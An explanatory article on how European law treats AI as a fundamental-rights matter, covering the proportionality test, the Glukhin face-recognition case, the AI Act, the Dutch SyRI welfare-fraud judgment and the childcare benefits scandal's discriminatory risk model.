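# Artificial Intelligence as a Fundamental-Rights Issue in European Institutions and Civil Society

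## Fundamental rights in European law and the bodies that defend them

Fundamental rights are entitlements that the law guarantees to people and that public authorities may restrict only under set conditions. They include privacy, equal treatment and access to a court. Much of the public argument about artificial intelligence in Europe has been about these rights. When a city installs face-recognition cameras, or a welfare office uses software to identify suspected fraudsters, European regulators, judges and campaign groups have usually asked whether the system infringes a right that the law already protects. This is the fundamental-rights framing of AI. Other people worry mainly that the most advanced models could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. The two concerns are compatible, but they lead to different questions and different kinds of law.

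### Two texts and two courts

Two documents protect fundamental rights at the European level. The older is the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), a treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in 1950. The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union and has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries. Its court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, hears complaints against these states. The newer document is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter), which the EU proclaimed in 2000 and which became binding on 1 December 2009. According to a 2025 guide by FRA, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the Charter has the same legal status as the EU's founding treaties. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets the Charter.

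The Convention binds a state whatever law its officials are applying, but the Charter binds member states "only when they are implementing Union law", under Article 51, reproduced in FRA's *Title VII General provisions*. The Charter also binds the EU's own bodies. The limit on member states matters less for AI than one might expect, because EU data-protection law already covers most of what public offices and companies do with personal data. A national welfare agency that scores its clients will therefore often be acting within EU law.

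The Charter and the Convention overlap heavily. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give more protection. The Charter goes beyond the Convention's minimum in several places. The important one here is data protection, which has its own article in the Charter but none in the Convention.

The routes to the two courts also differ. The European Commission's *Regional and international dimensions of the Charter* explains that a person can go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg only after trying every domestic remedy. Cases usually reach the Court of Justice in Luxembourg when a national judge is unsure what EU law requires and sends it a question.

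The EU has never joined the European Convention on Human Rights, although its treaties oblige it to, so the Strasbourg court rejects complaints against it as inadmissible. The Court of Justice blocked a first accession agreement in December 2014. In *EU Court opinion a major setback for human rights in Europe*, the International Commission of Jurists, Amnesty International and the AIRE Centre regretted the ruling because accession was meant to bind the EU's institutions to the Convention. Negotiators reached a revised agreement in 2023, and the Court of Justice has set a hearing on it for 7 and 8 December 2026. In *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, the legal scholar Graham Butler (2026) argues that the court should block this agreement too. The agreement would let Strasbourg judges review EU foreign-policy acts that the Court of Justice cannot review, and the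 treaties on that point have not changed since 2014. For now, someone who believes that an EU law on AI breaches the Convention can bring a case in Strasbourg only against a state that applied the law.

### The rights that recur in disputes about AI

Five rights come up again and again.

| Right | Charter | Convention | How AI can touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Article 1 | No separate article | Officials treat a person as a score and nothing more |
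| Private life | Article 7 | Article 8 | Cameras or software track where people go and whom they meet |
| Protection of personal data | Article 8 | No separate article; judges draw it from Article 8 | Companies collect data for one purpose and reuse it to train a model |
| Non-discrimination | Article 21 | Article 14 | A system flags people of one ethnic origin more often than others |
| Effective remedy and fair trial | Article 47 | Articles 13 and 6 | A person cannot find out how a decision came about, or contest it |

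The numbering can confuse newcomers because Article 8 protects private life in the Convention and personal data in the Charter. The two rights are related but distinct. A shop that keeps an accurate, harmless list of its customers' names is handling personal data and has certain duties to those customers, even if nobody would say it had intruded on their private lives.

The official explanation printed with FRA's *Article 1* describes dignity as "the real basis of fundamental rights". Dignity is also the vaguest of the five rights, and in disputes about AI it tends to support arguments that rest mainly on one of the others. The right to a remedy is less well known than privacy, but opaque software makes it especially hard to exercise, because someone who never learns that a computer flagged them cannot appeal.

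### The proportionality test, step by step

A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute, and no purpose justifies limiting them. But the state may limit the rights to privacy and data protection if it can justify the limit, and courts and regulators use the proportionality test to check the justification. Article 52(1) of the Charter sets five conditions for a limit. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, has explained in guidelines for lawmakers that the conditions must be checked in a set order. EDPS (2019) gives the fullest account.

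In a hypothetical example, the police in a mid-sized city mount a camera over the entrance to the main railway station. Software converts each passing face into a numerical template and compares it with a watch list of 200 people wanted for violent crimes. About 40,000 people walk through the entrance every day.

The five conditions apply only if the camera interferes with someone's rights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national data-protection regulators agree common positions, says in its 2023 guidelines on police face recognition that processing a face in this way is a serious interference, even if the software finds no match and deletes the template at once. The European Court of Human Rights quoted these guidelines at length in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). On this view, the police have to justify using the camera on all 40,000 people, not only the 200 on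 the list.

The first condition is a basis in law. People must be able to find the rule and foresee roughly how the police will use it. If the police can point only to a general power to "gather evidence", the camera probably fails this condition, and the analysis stops. In most cases, the EDPB expects a dedicated law that specifies the types of crime and excludes petty offences.

Even if parliament has passed such a law, the use of the camera must still respect the essence of the rights, meaning that it may not deprive them of all substance. One camera at one entrance probably meets this requirement for private life. A network that followed everyone through the city and stored their movements for years would be much harder to defend, and no gain in security could justify it at this stage.

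Finding people wanted for violent crimes is plainly an objective of public interest that the law recognises, but the police must also show that the camera helps achieve it. The camera would not help if wanted people avoided the station.

Necessity is usually the harder condition. The camera must be effective, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim. The EDPB says police should examine alternatives such as extra staff, more frequent patrols or better street lighting, depending on the purpose. When the EDPS was drafting its guidelines, EDRi (2019), a network of digital-rights groups, wanted lawmakers to assess how well existing measures work before adding another, and wanted the necessity test to count as failed if they had not.

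The remaining test is proportionality in the narrow sense, which weighs the benefit against the intrusion. A checklist by the EDPS (2020) breaks the intrusion into scope (how many people), extent (what data, and for how long) and intensity (how much the data reveal about private lives). Here the scope is very large, and almost everyone affected is innocent. Errors also count, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has warned that an error rate of even 0.1% can matter at a place like a train station. If the software wrongly flags one innocent passer-by in a thousand, the camera produces about 40 false alarms a day. Even if it also catches one wanted person a day, which would be a remarkable success, about 40 of every 41 alerts point the police at the wrong person.

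A measure that fails at this point can sometimes be revised to pass. The police might run the camera for two weeks after a specific threat, with a judge's permission, instant deletion and a human check of every alert. Some lawyers would accept that version, but the EDPB would not, since it holds that identifying people at a distance in public spaces "does not have a place in a democratic society". The test structures the argument and exposes weak justifications, but reasonable people can apply all of it and still disagree about the final weighing.

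Under the shorter test in Article 8(2) of the Convention, an interference must have a basis in law, pursue one of the listed aims, such as preventing crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to facial recognition in the Glukhin case. Glukhin had staged a one-man protest in the Moscow underground with a cardboard figure holding a banner. Police found pictures of the protest on the messaging service Telegram, identified him in less than two days, and arrested him on the underground several days later. His offence was failing to notify the authorities of the protest in advance.

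Russian law did not require the police to record their use of face recognition, so Glukhin could not prove that they had used it. The court accepted that they had, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how quickly they identified him. It strongly doubted the quality of the Russian law, but assumed a legitimate aim and decided the case on necessity, finding such an intrusive tool out of all proportion to a minor, peaceful offence. The court found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

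The judges said they were ruling only on what had happened to this man, not on face recognition in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, therefore reads the judgment as requiring detailed rules and safeguards while leaving the technology lawful in principle. This is typical of rights litigation, where a court can uphold one person's rights and set conditions for the next case, but a general ban normally has to come from legislators.

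### Who makes the rules and who contests them

Three institutions make EU laws. The Commission drafts a proposal, which the European Parliament and the Council can each amend. Voters elect the Parliament directly, while the Council consists of ministers from the national governments. The proposal becomes law only when both approve the same text. The Commission also enforces some of the resulting rules, including those for the most capable AI models.

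Data protection authorities are the regulators with the most immediate power over many AI systems. Every EU country has at least one; Italy's is called the Garante. They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. They can demand information, order a company to stop processing data, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings the authorities together, issues guidelines and can settle disputes between them by binding decision. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), based in Vienna, does research and gives advice but cannot fine anyone or rule on complaints.

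Non-governmental rights groups also work on AI, under a human-rights or digital-rights mandate. European Digital Rights (EDRi) coordinates its members' campaigns from Brussels. Access Now is an international digital-rights organisation with a Brussels office. AlgorithmWatch, founded in Berlin, specialises in automated decisions. Amnesty International is by far the oldest and largest of the four, and AI is a small part of its work.

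These groups have no power to compel anyone, so they try to influence those who do. They answer consultations, for instance. In its submission *EDPB’s guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022), AlgorithmWatch complained that authorities often deploy face recognition in secret and without the necessary safeguards. The groups also intervene in other people's cases, as the free-expression group Article 19 did in Glukhin's, and bring their own. *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026) describes a long fight over Belgian laws on the mass storage of communications data. Two such laws fell after judgments from Luxembourg, and an EDRi member is among the organisations now challenging the third. That dispute is not about AI, but it shows why the groups, which have beaten governments in court before, put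 such faith in litigation.

### The AI Act in outline

The EU's main law on AI is the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024. It sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk, a design that rights groups disputed from the start. The Act bans the top tier, unacceptable risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine forbidden practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition at work and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. A 2026 amendment added the ninth, "nudification" apps and similar systems, and that ban applies from December 2026. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan, are legal but require testing, documentation and human oversight, and some users must assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots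 mainly must be identified as AI. Most AI falls into the lowest tier and faces no new obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. Their makers must document them and respect copyright, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this last group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Systems built exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes are exempt from the Act.

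### Rights questions and questions about mass harm

Framing an issue means presenting it so that some features stand out, which suggests a particular view of what is wrong and who should fix it. A newspaper could present the station camera as a crime story, with the police chief as the expert and arrests as the measure of success, or as a story about bad software that better engineering would fix. In the fundamental-rights framing, the central figure is the traveller whose face the camera scans, and the question is whether the state can justify scanning it. The state might be unable to do so even if the camera were perfectly accurate.

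Frontier and catastrophic risk is the danger that the most advanced AI models cause mass harm, with human extinction as the extreme case. The Commission says, for example, that powerful models might enable chemical, biological or nuclear attacks or large-scale cyberattacks, or escape human control.

The legal procedures described above are hard to apply to such a danger. A new model might, for example, be able to help a small group of people make a dangerous virus. On the day of its release, nobody's rights have been infringed, so there is no applicant like Glukhin to bring a case and no official decision for a judge to examine. Assessing the danger means asking how likely misuse is, how many people might die, and how much a given safeguard lowers the odds. Rights courts mostly provide remedies after the event, which would be too late for anyone the virus had killed.

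The two overlap. Article 2 of both the Charter and the Convention protects the right to life, and the Strasbourg court has long held that states must take reasonable steps against dangers to life that they know about. A lawyer could try to base a case about catastrophic risk on that duty. Prevention also raises rights questions. If a government ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for signs of weapons-making, it would interfere with the private lives of millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and it would have to justify the order under the same five conditions as the camera at the station.

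## The 2020 Dutch judgment against the SyRI welfare-fraud system

On 5 February 2020, three judges in The Hague found that the law behind a Dutch welfare-fraud system failed the proportionality test under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government used the system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (System Risk Indication, or SyRI), to pick out people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, call the ruling one of the first to halt an automated welfare system under Article 8 of the Convention. The ruling was narrower than the ban campaigners soon described, and it left the Dutch parliament free to pass another law on pooling government data four years later.

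### How SyRI produced a risk report

Dutch agencies were matching records long before SyRI had its own law. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, officials compared how much water benefit claimants in 65 municipalities used with what they had declared about their households. Someone who claimed to live alone but used enough water for two people came under suspicion. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis from 2014. Christiaan van Veen, a human-rights lawyer at New York University, wrote for OpenGlobalRights that the bill "sailed through Parliament" without meaningful debate, despite harsh criticism from the data protection authority.

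The law allowed officials to link 17 categories of data. The Hague District Court's full judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), lists them, including data on work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, fines, student finance, duties to attend integration courses, and whether a person had health insurance. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had found it difficult to think of personal data that the list left out.

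A project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to use SyRI for a stated purpose. Each body handed over its relevant data. A private foundation, the Inlichtingenbureau, merged the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and ran the result through a risk model. A person scored points for each risk indicator they matched, with more points for rarer ones, and a total above a preset threshold counted as a potential hit. One of the few indicators the government described was having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering multiple vehicles in a short time. The foundation then decrypted the hits and sent them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who decided which ones deserved investigation. The minister issued risk reports for those.

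A risk report stayed in a register for up to two years, where the participating bodies could use it and police and prosecutors could ask for it. The report did not stop anyone's benefits, and nobody had to tell the person concerned about it. The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette, but residents would normally learn about their own report only if they asked or if an investigation followed.

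Officials started five projects under the 2014 law, including two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. It kept the risk model, the indicators and the data used in each project secret, even from the judges. *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019), the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's eyewitness report of the October 2019 hearing, recounts that the state's lawyer said people who knew water use was an indicator might leave their taps running. The lawyer also conceded that the authorities usually had no specific evidence of more fraud in the chosen neighbourhoods. The state considered the higher number of people on benefits there a sufficient reason to choose them.

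### The claimants and Philip Alston

A coalition sued the state in March 2018. Its members were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the Civil Rights Protection Platform, Privacy First, an association of psychotherapy practices, and the National Clients' Council, which speaks for benefit claimants. Two well-known authors, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, also sued, and FNV, the country's largest trade union, joined later that year. In Privacy First's *Court hearing in case against System Risk Indication (SyRI)*, the coalition explained that it wanted officials to start from a concrete suspicion, and that it did not oppose fighting fraud.

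The court refused to hear the claims of the Clients' Council, which had no legal personality, and of both authors, who had not shown that SyRI had processed any data about them. Few people could have shown this, since the state did not have to tell them if it had processed their data. The case could proceed because Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of a general interest.

Van Veen argues that the union FNV changed what had been a fairly ordinary privacy case. FNV campaigned in two poor neighbourhoods of Rotterdam, where residents felt insulted, and the mayor withdrew the city from the project in the summer of 2019. Privacy First attributes the withdrawal to a dispute with the ministry, which also wanted to use police and healthcare data. Around the same time, the newspaper de Volkskrant obtained internal evaluations and reported that the five projects had caught no fraudsters.

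Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, filed an amicus brief (a submission from a non-party) in the case in October 2019. He compared SyRI to an investigator who visits every household in an area without permission and searches for signs of fraud. People would resist that immediately, he argued, but they tolerated the digital version because they could not see it. He also pointed out that similar systems aimed at tax fraud by better-off people had met fierce opposition and soon disappeared. In October 2019 he also told the UN General Assembly, in *Report of the Special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019), that the "digital welfare state" already existed or was emerging in many countries.

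Alston's main addition was the right to social security. According to Leijten's *The Dutch SyRI Case*, Alston reasoned that because only a small percentage of claimants commit fraud, claimants have a right not to be singled out for disproportionately intrusive monitoring.

### Why the law failed under Article 8(2)

The claimants relied on the Convention because Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but may set it aside if it conflicts with a treaty. Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, but they disagreed about whether the state could justify the interference.

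The judges readily accepted SyRI's aim of combating fraud. Social security depends on public support, which fraud erodes, and no one contested the state's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. When the claimants objected that SyRI had not worked, the court replied that Strasbourg case law does not require a state to show beforehand that a measure is effective. This was generous to the government, since a system with no confirmed fraud detections in five projects would have struggled to pass the stricter test that European regulators apply to police cameras.

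The court also left open whether the legislation was clear and foreseeable enough to count as a proper basis in law. It did not need to decide this because the legislation failed at the next step, the balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life.

To assess the balance, the judges used three principles from EU data-protection law: transparency (people should be able to find out what happens to their data), purpose limitation (officials should use data only for compatible purposes) and data minimisation (officials should use no more data than they need). Appelman and colleagues find this step poorly justified, because the Convention and EU law are separate legal orders and the court could have applied the GDPR directly. They suspect that the judges relied on the Convention because it was more flexible and spared them a technical analysis.

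The judgment rested mainly on SyRI's lack of transparency and verifiability. The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, while the claimants called it a dragnet that used deep learning. The judges could not tell who was right because the state had shown them neither the model nor the indicators. They assumed that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but noted that the law would have allowed it. They also could not check the state's claim that the inspectorate had validated the model.

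Secrecy also affected the people in the files, who could hardly contest a risk report if they did not know that it existed or how it was produced. The court extended this concern to people whom SyRI had cleared, who should also reasonably be able to follow what happens to their data, even if officials delete it within weeks.

No independent body examined a project before it started. Each participating body judged whether its own data were necessary, but nobody had to assess the intrusion caused by combining all the files. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraudsters. The court considered this too little protection given how much data the system could use.

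The judges held that the law was inadequate because it neither opened the indicators and the model to scrutiny nor added other safeguards to make up for the secrecy. They did not require full publication, so a government could keep parts of a fraud model confidential if it protected people enough in other ways.

### What the judges left open

The court found it unnecessary to rule on many of the claims, and rejected some others.

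| Issue | What the court did |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | Saw a risk of bias by income or migration background, but did not find that SyRI had discriminated |
| Use in poor districts only | Held that this does not breach Article 8 in every case |
| Automated decisions | Found that a risk report significantly affects a person, but did not decide whether the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions applied |
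| Fair trial and effective remedy | Did not assess |
| Risk profiling by inspectors | Held that it does not in itself breach Article 8 |
| The secret risk model | Refused to order disclosure |
| Data already collected | Refused to order destruction |

The judges reasoned that a model processing so much data could pick up links based on bias, and that nobody could check whether the safeguards prevented this. They therefore treated possible bias as another reason to require transparency. Appelman and colleagues worry that this makes discrimination look like a technical fault that disclosure can fix. The worry is reasonable, since a ministry could publish every indicator and still send inspectors only to poor neighbourhoods. The court also did not decide whether SyRI had treated the residents of those neighbourhoods unequally.

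The claimants argued that SyRI made automated decisions, because the inspectorate's analysts only removed obvious errors and so in effect the software decided who received a risk report. The state denied this. If the court had agreed with the claimants, it would have had to consider whether the GDPR's exceptions applied, and its answer might have affected any agency whose staff mostly approve what a computer suggests.

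### Did the ruling ban welfare algorithms?

The operative part of the judgment declares that Section 65 of the relevant act and one chapter of the accompanying decree have no binding effect towards the successful claimants and the people they represent. It does not order the government to halt SyRI, although many accounts imply that it does. The coalition's own announcement, published by Privacy First, was titled *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*, and Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) reported that the court had ordered the government to halt SyRI.

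The result for SyRI was much the same, because the minister had lost the legal basis for processing the data and the government did not appeal. But the difference is large for other systems. The court left in place Section 64 of the same act, which lets agencies share data to fight fraud, and earlier Dutch rulings that allowed agencies to match a limited set of data using profiles based on objective criteria. It also agreed with the state that it should use new technology against fraud.

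The court weighed SyRI's defects together and did not say which of them would have made it unlawful alone. It therefore did not set out the requirements for a lawful version, but its reasoning suggests what they would be. The government would have to disclose the indicators and how it validated them, or let an independent body inspect them in confidence. Someone outside the project would have to review the whole combination of files in advance. The law would have to permit far fewer kinds of data, and people would need to know about reports on them. A city that compared its address register with its housing-benefit records, informed everyone involved and had an outside auditor test the method would probably have a good case.

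Risk profiling continued. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) argued that people in the Netherlands still lacked adequate protection against discriminatory profiles, despite the attention that followed the childcare benefits scandal. In a separate submission to parliament, Amnesty complained that the student-finance agency had taken ten years to stop using its risk profiles after the first signs of possible discrimination.

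### The data-sharing law of 2024

Within months of the judgment, the government proposed the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS in Dutch), which opponents called "Super SyRI". The bill gave groups of public bodies, in some cases with private partners, a legal basis for pooling and analysing data. Appelman and colleagues noted that the government could later add partnerships by decree, including ones for social welfare. They thought this was hard to reconcile with the court's view that a state has a "special responsibility" to strike the right balance when it uses new technology, because Parliament would be approving a framework before anyone knew what systems it would contain.

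The Senate passed an amended version of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act in June 2024, and it took effect on 1 March 2025. It covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The act therefore does not replace SyRI, though it raises the same legal questions.

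The Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS) is clearly better than the SyRI legislation in some respects. People are notified when organisations exchange their data under the act, the trade magazine Computable reported. A second act, Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), guarantees parliament a say before the government adds further partnerships. The Council of State advised against a framework law in 2019, but after several rounds of amendments it concluded that the changes largely met its requirements, according to Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS) deel 1*.

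In a May 2024 letter to the Senate, the groups that had defeated SyRI warned that partnerships could pool suspicions, tip-offs and entire blacklists as well as facts, from public and private sources (SyRI coalitie, 2024). The data protection authority had opposed several drafts of the bill. On the day it passed the bill, the Senate also rejected a motion on anti-discrimination measures and training for the partnerships (Eerste Kamer, *Stemming motie Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2024).

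The WGS seems to meet the 2020 standard only in part. It does well on notification and parliamentary control, but its verifiability is more doubtful, and that was the main ground on which the court ruled against SyRI. The Council of State's approval carries weight, but it concerned the text of a bill, and a court would also want to know whether outsiders can check the analyses that the partnerships run. The political debate has meanwhile moved on to profiling itself. A state commission had advised stopping data-driven profiling in crime-fighting, and in May 2026 Privacy First asked parliament to extend that advice to banks and other companies.

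### How campaigners and scholars abroad used the case

On the day of the judgment, Alston said it set "a strong legal precedent for other courts to follow", in a UN statement that Scoop republished as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). In *The SyRI case*, the British group Privacy International presented the judgment as a victory for benefit claimants around the world. A Dutch district court's ruling does not bind courts in other countries, but this one rests on Article 8 of the Convention, so lawyers in any Council of Europe state can cite it in their own courts as an example of how to apply that article.

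Others focused more on how the coalition had won. Van Veen credited the cooperation between privacy groups, a union and a UN expert, which attracted international newspapers and made poverty an issue in the case alongside surveillance. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human-rights organisation in Budapest, tells the story of the case through a resident of one of the targeted neighbourhoods who spoke regularly to the media.

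Leijten, a constitutional lawyer at Leiden University, welcomed the outcome but regretted that privacy had dominated both the judgment and the press coverage. She argues that the right to social security also requires transparency and equal treatment, and that a case built on it would have put the treatment of poor people at the centre. She acknowledges that the claimants relied on privacy because the court could enforce it, whereas Dutch judges generally cannot apply international social rights directly and the Convention protects social security only in part.

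## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

While the SyRI case was before the court in The Hague, journalists and members of parliament were uncovering a much larger injustice in the Dutch welfare system. For years the tax authority had treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly without good reason, and had ordered them to repay childcare benefits they had already spent on childcare. The affair brought down the government in January 2021. The tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm, which many people abroad blame for the scandal, but strict rules and the officials and judges who applied them caused more of the harm.

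### How a small mistake became a large debt

Parents who work or study can claim back part of what they pay a registered childcare provider. Under the rates that applied in 2021, the poorest families got back up to 96% and the richest about a third. The tax authority's benefits department pays in advance and settles the exact amount later. Parents whose income or childcare hours change can therefore have to repay money, and poor families can owe the most because they receive the most.

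*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry committee (the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag), is the main account of what went wrong. The committee's eight members of parliament questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020 and demanded documents from the ministries. Their task was to find out what ministers had known about the hard line on fraud and why it had lasted so long.

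The scandal stemmed partly from the law. In 2004 the Council of State advised the government to let officials depart from the benefit rules in distressing cases. The government refused because it wanted the department to run like a machine, and parliament went along with this. The law did not specify what should happen to parents who had paid only part of their own share of the childcare bill. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that officials should judge each case individually and could reduce the benefit in proportion, though he considered a stricter reading arguable. The department chose the stricter reading. Under what the inquiry calls the "all-or-nothing" approach, a parent who had underpaid, or whose contract lacked a signature, lost the benefit for the whole year.

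In 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch benefits by using false addresses. The department received an extra €25 million a year for checks, and had to earn it back by paying out less in benefits. A new team, CAF, targeted people and agencies that organised fraud. When officials suspected a childcare agency, they could stop the benefits of all the parents who used it before looking at any parent's file. Senior officials assumed about 80% of such parents were in the wrong and 20% innocent, but the inquiry found no figures to support this. In the CAF 11 case, officials pursued the parents even though investigators had concluded that the agency was not committing fraud.

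Parents who owed money could normally ask for instalments they could afford, and after two years the department stopped actively collecting the rest. Officials denied this option to anyone they accused of "intent or gross negligence". These parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, and if they fell behind, the department could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019. The government later reviewed a sample and judged 94% of the labels unjustified by current standards, for example because the file contained no proper reason or no clear evidence of intent.

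There is no definitive count of the victims. An early estimate was 26,000 parents, but 42,000 had come forward by mid-2021. By early 2025, the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of nearly 70,000 applicants as victims. Many had faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) lists unemployment, evictions, mental illness and divorce among the consequences.

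The national ombudsman described the treatment of 232 families in the CAF 11 case in August 2017, but the responsible ministers thought the case was isolated. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, changed his mind only in June 2019, after questions from journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws. The inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the tax authority, the legislature and the administrative courts had all failed to respect basic principles of the rule of law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. That day it also sent parliament its reply to the inquiry, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), and a scheme for lump-sum compensation. Rutte's party came first again in the election two months later, and he stayed on as prime minister.

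### The risk-classification model

The department ran its risk-classification model every month from April 2013 to November 2019. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020 by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. The authority's investigators visited the tax offices twice, interviewed staff and inspected the systems. They also obtained eight scorecards, which show how the model weighed its inputs at various dates between March 2016 and April 2019.

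Staff trained the model on earlier applications that they had classified as correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare location. Each indicator carried points, and the total gave a risk score between 0 and 1. In principle, officials checked every application that scored above 0.8, then the highest-scoring applications below that.

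One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being Dutch raised the risk score, although the department's director said that this alone could not produce a high score. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. The indicator was dropped in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer had predictive value, not because anyone had objected to it.

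An application with a high score went to an official, who often asked for documents. The score itself did not determine whether the family was entitled to benefit. The official could not see which indicators had produced the score, so they could not tell whether a family had been selected because of an unusual contract or a foreign nationality.

Accounts differ on what happened to payments during the check. Amnesty International writes that selection led immediately to suspension. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits department, now called Dienst Toeslagen, new applicants had to wait, while families who had reported a change kept their old amount until the check was over. The data protection authority's description fits the department's version better. But the department also admits that in some procedures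 officials stopped families' benefits when they sent a reminder, instead of waiting until the deadline in the reminder had passed, as the law required.

### From a score to a repayment order

A hypothetical couple, based on the procedures these investigations describe, shows how the parts fitted together. Their childcare costs €12,000 in 2016. They receive €11,000 in benefit and should pay the remaining €1,000 themselves. The mother, who is the applicant, has only Ghanaian nationality. In December she reports that their youngest child is spending more hours in childcare.

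The model compares this change with past applications. The childcare location is far from the family's home, the applicant is not Dutch, and several other indicators count against her. The score is 0.86, so the change goes to an official, and the couple must wait for the increase.

The official writes to ask for the contract, the hours and proof of payment. A phone call might clear up misunderstandings, but officials seldom make one. The couple's bank statements show they have paid €700 of their €1,000 share. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the official sets their benefit for all of 2016 at zero, and they must repay €11,000. If the department had reduced the benefit in proportion to what they had paid, they would have owed €275.

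The couple cannot pay, so they ask for affordable instalments. A February 2016 memo proposed automatically giving the "intent or gross negligence" label to parents who owed more than €3,000. The inquiry could not establish what happened to the proposal, but Dienst Toeslagen confirms that during some periods a debt above a certain amount led directly to the label. If the couple are labelled, they must pay about €458 a month for two years. They can object, but the department handles objections slowly and without much independence. They can also go to court, but in 2017 they would probably have lost.

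The model had no further role once the official opened the file. The couple would have received the same order if the official had chosen them because their benefit was large or their childcare agency was under suspicion.

### The fines and Amnesty's report

The data protection authority began its investigation after a tip-off in 2017. The tax authority first replied that it did not use nationality to select people for checks and held no data on second nationalities. In April 2019 the department's director admitted that this answer was wrong or incomplete.

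Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the department had violated data-protection law in three ways. It had kept data it did not need on Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used nationality in the risk model, and used nationality to search for organised fraud. The last two were also discriminatory. Nationality matters for entitlement, since foreigners can claim only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. A foreigner with a permanent permit therefore got the same points as one with no right to benefit.

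The search for organised fraud was cruder. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, using a database query rather than the risk model. This is the clearest known case of officials treating a whole national group as suspect.

In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that "unlawful processing with an algorithm has violated the right to non-discrimination." The government had already accepted the findings, as the junior finance minister reminded parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). In 2022 the regulator fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a register of suspected fraud that covered at least 244,273 people. The register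 served the whole tax authority, and many people in it had nothing to do with childcare benefit. Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so they mattered mostly as official findings of wrongdoing.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines*, published in October 2021, relied on the data protection authority's investigation, parliamentary papers and government letters, and did not test the model. Its contribution was a legal argument that using nationality in this way amounted to racial profiling. European courts treat shared nationality as one of the things that can define an ethnic group, and the tax authority's use of it implied that foreigners were more likely to cheat.

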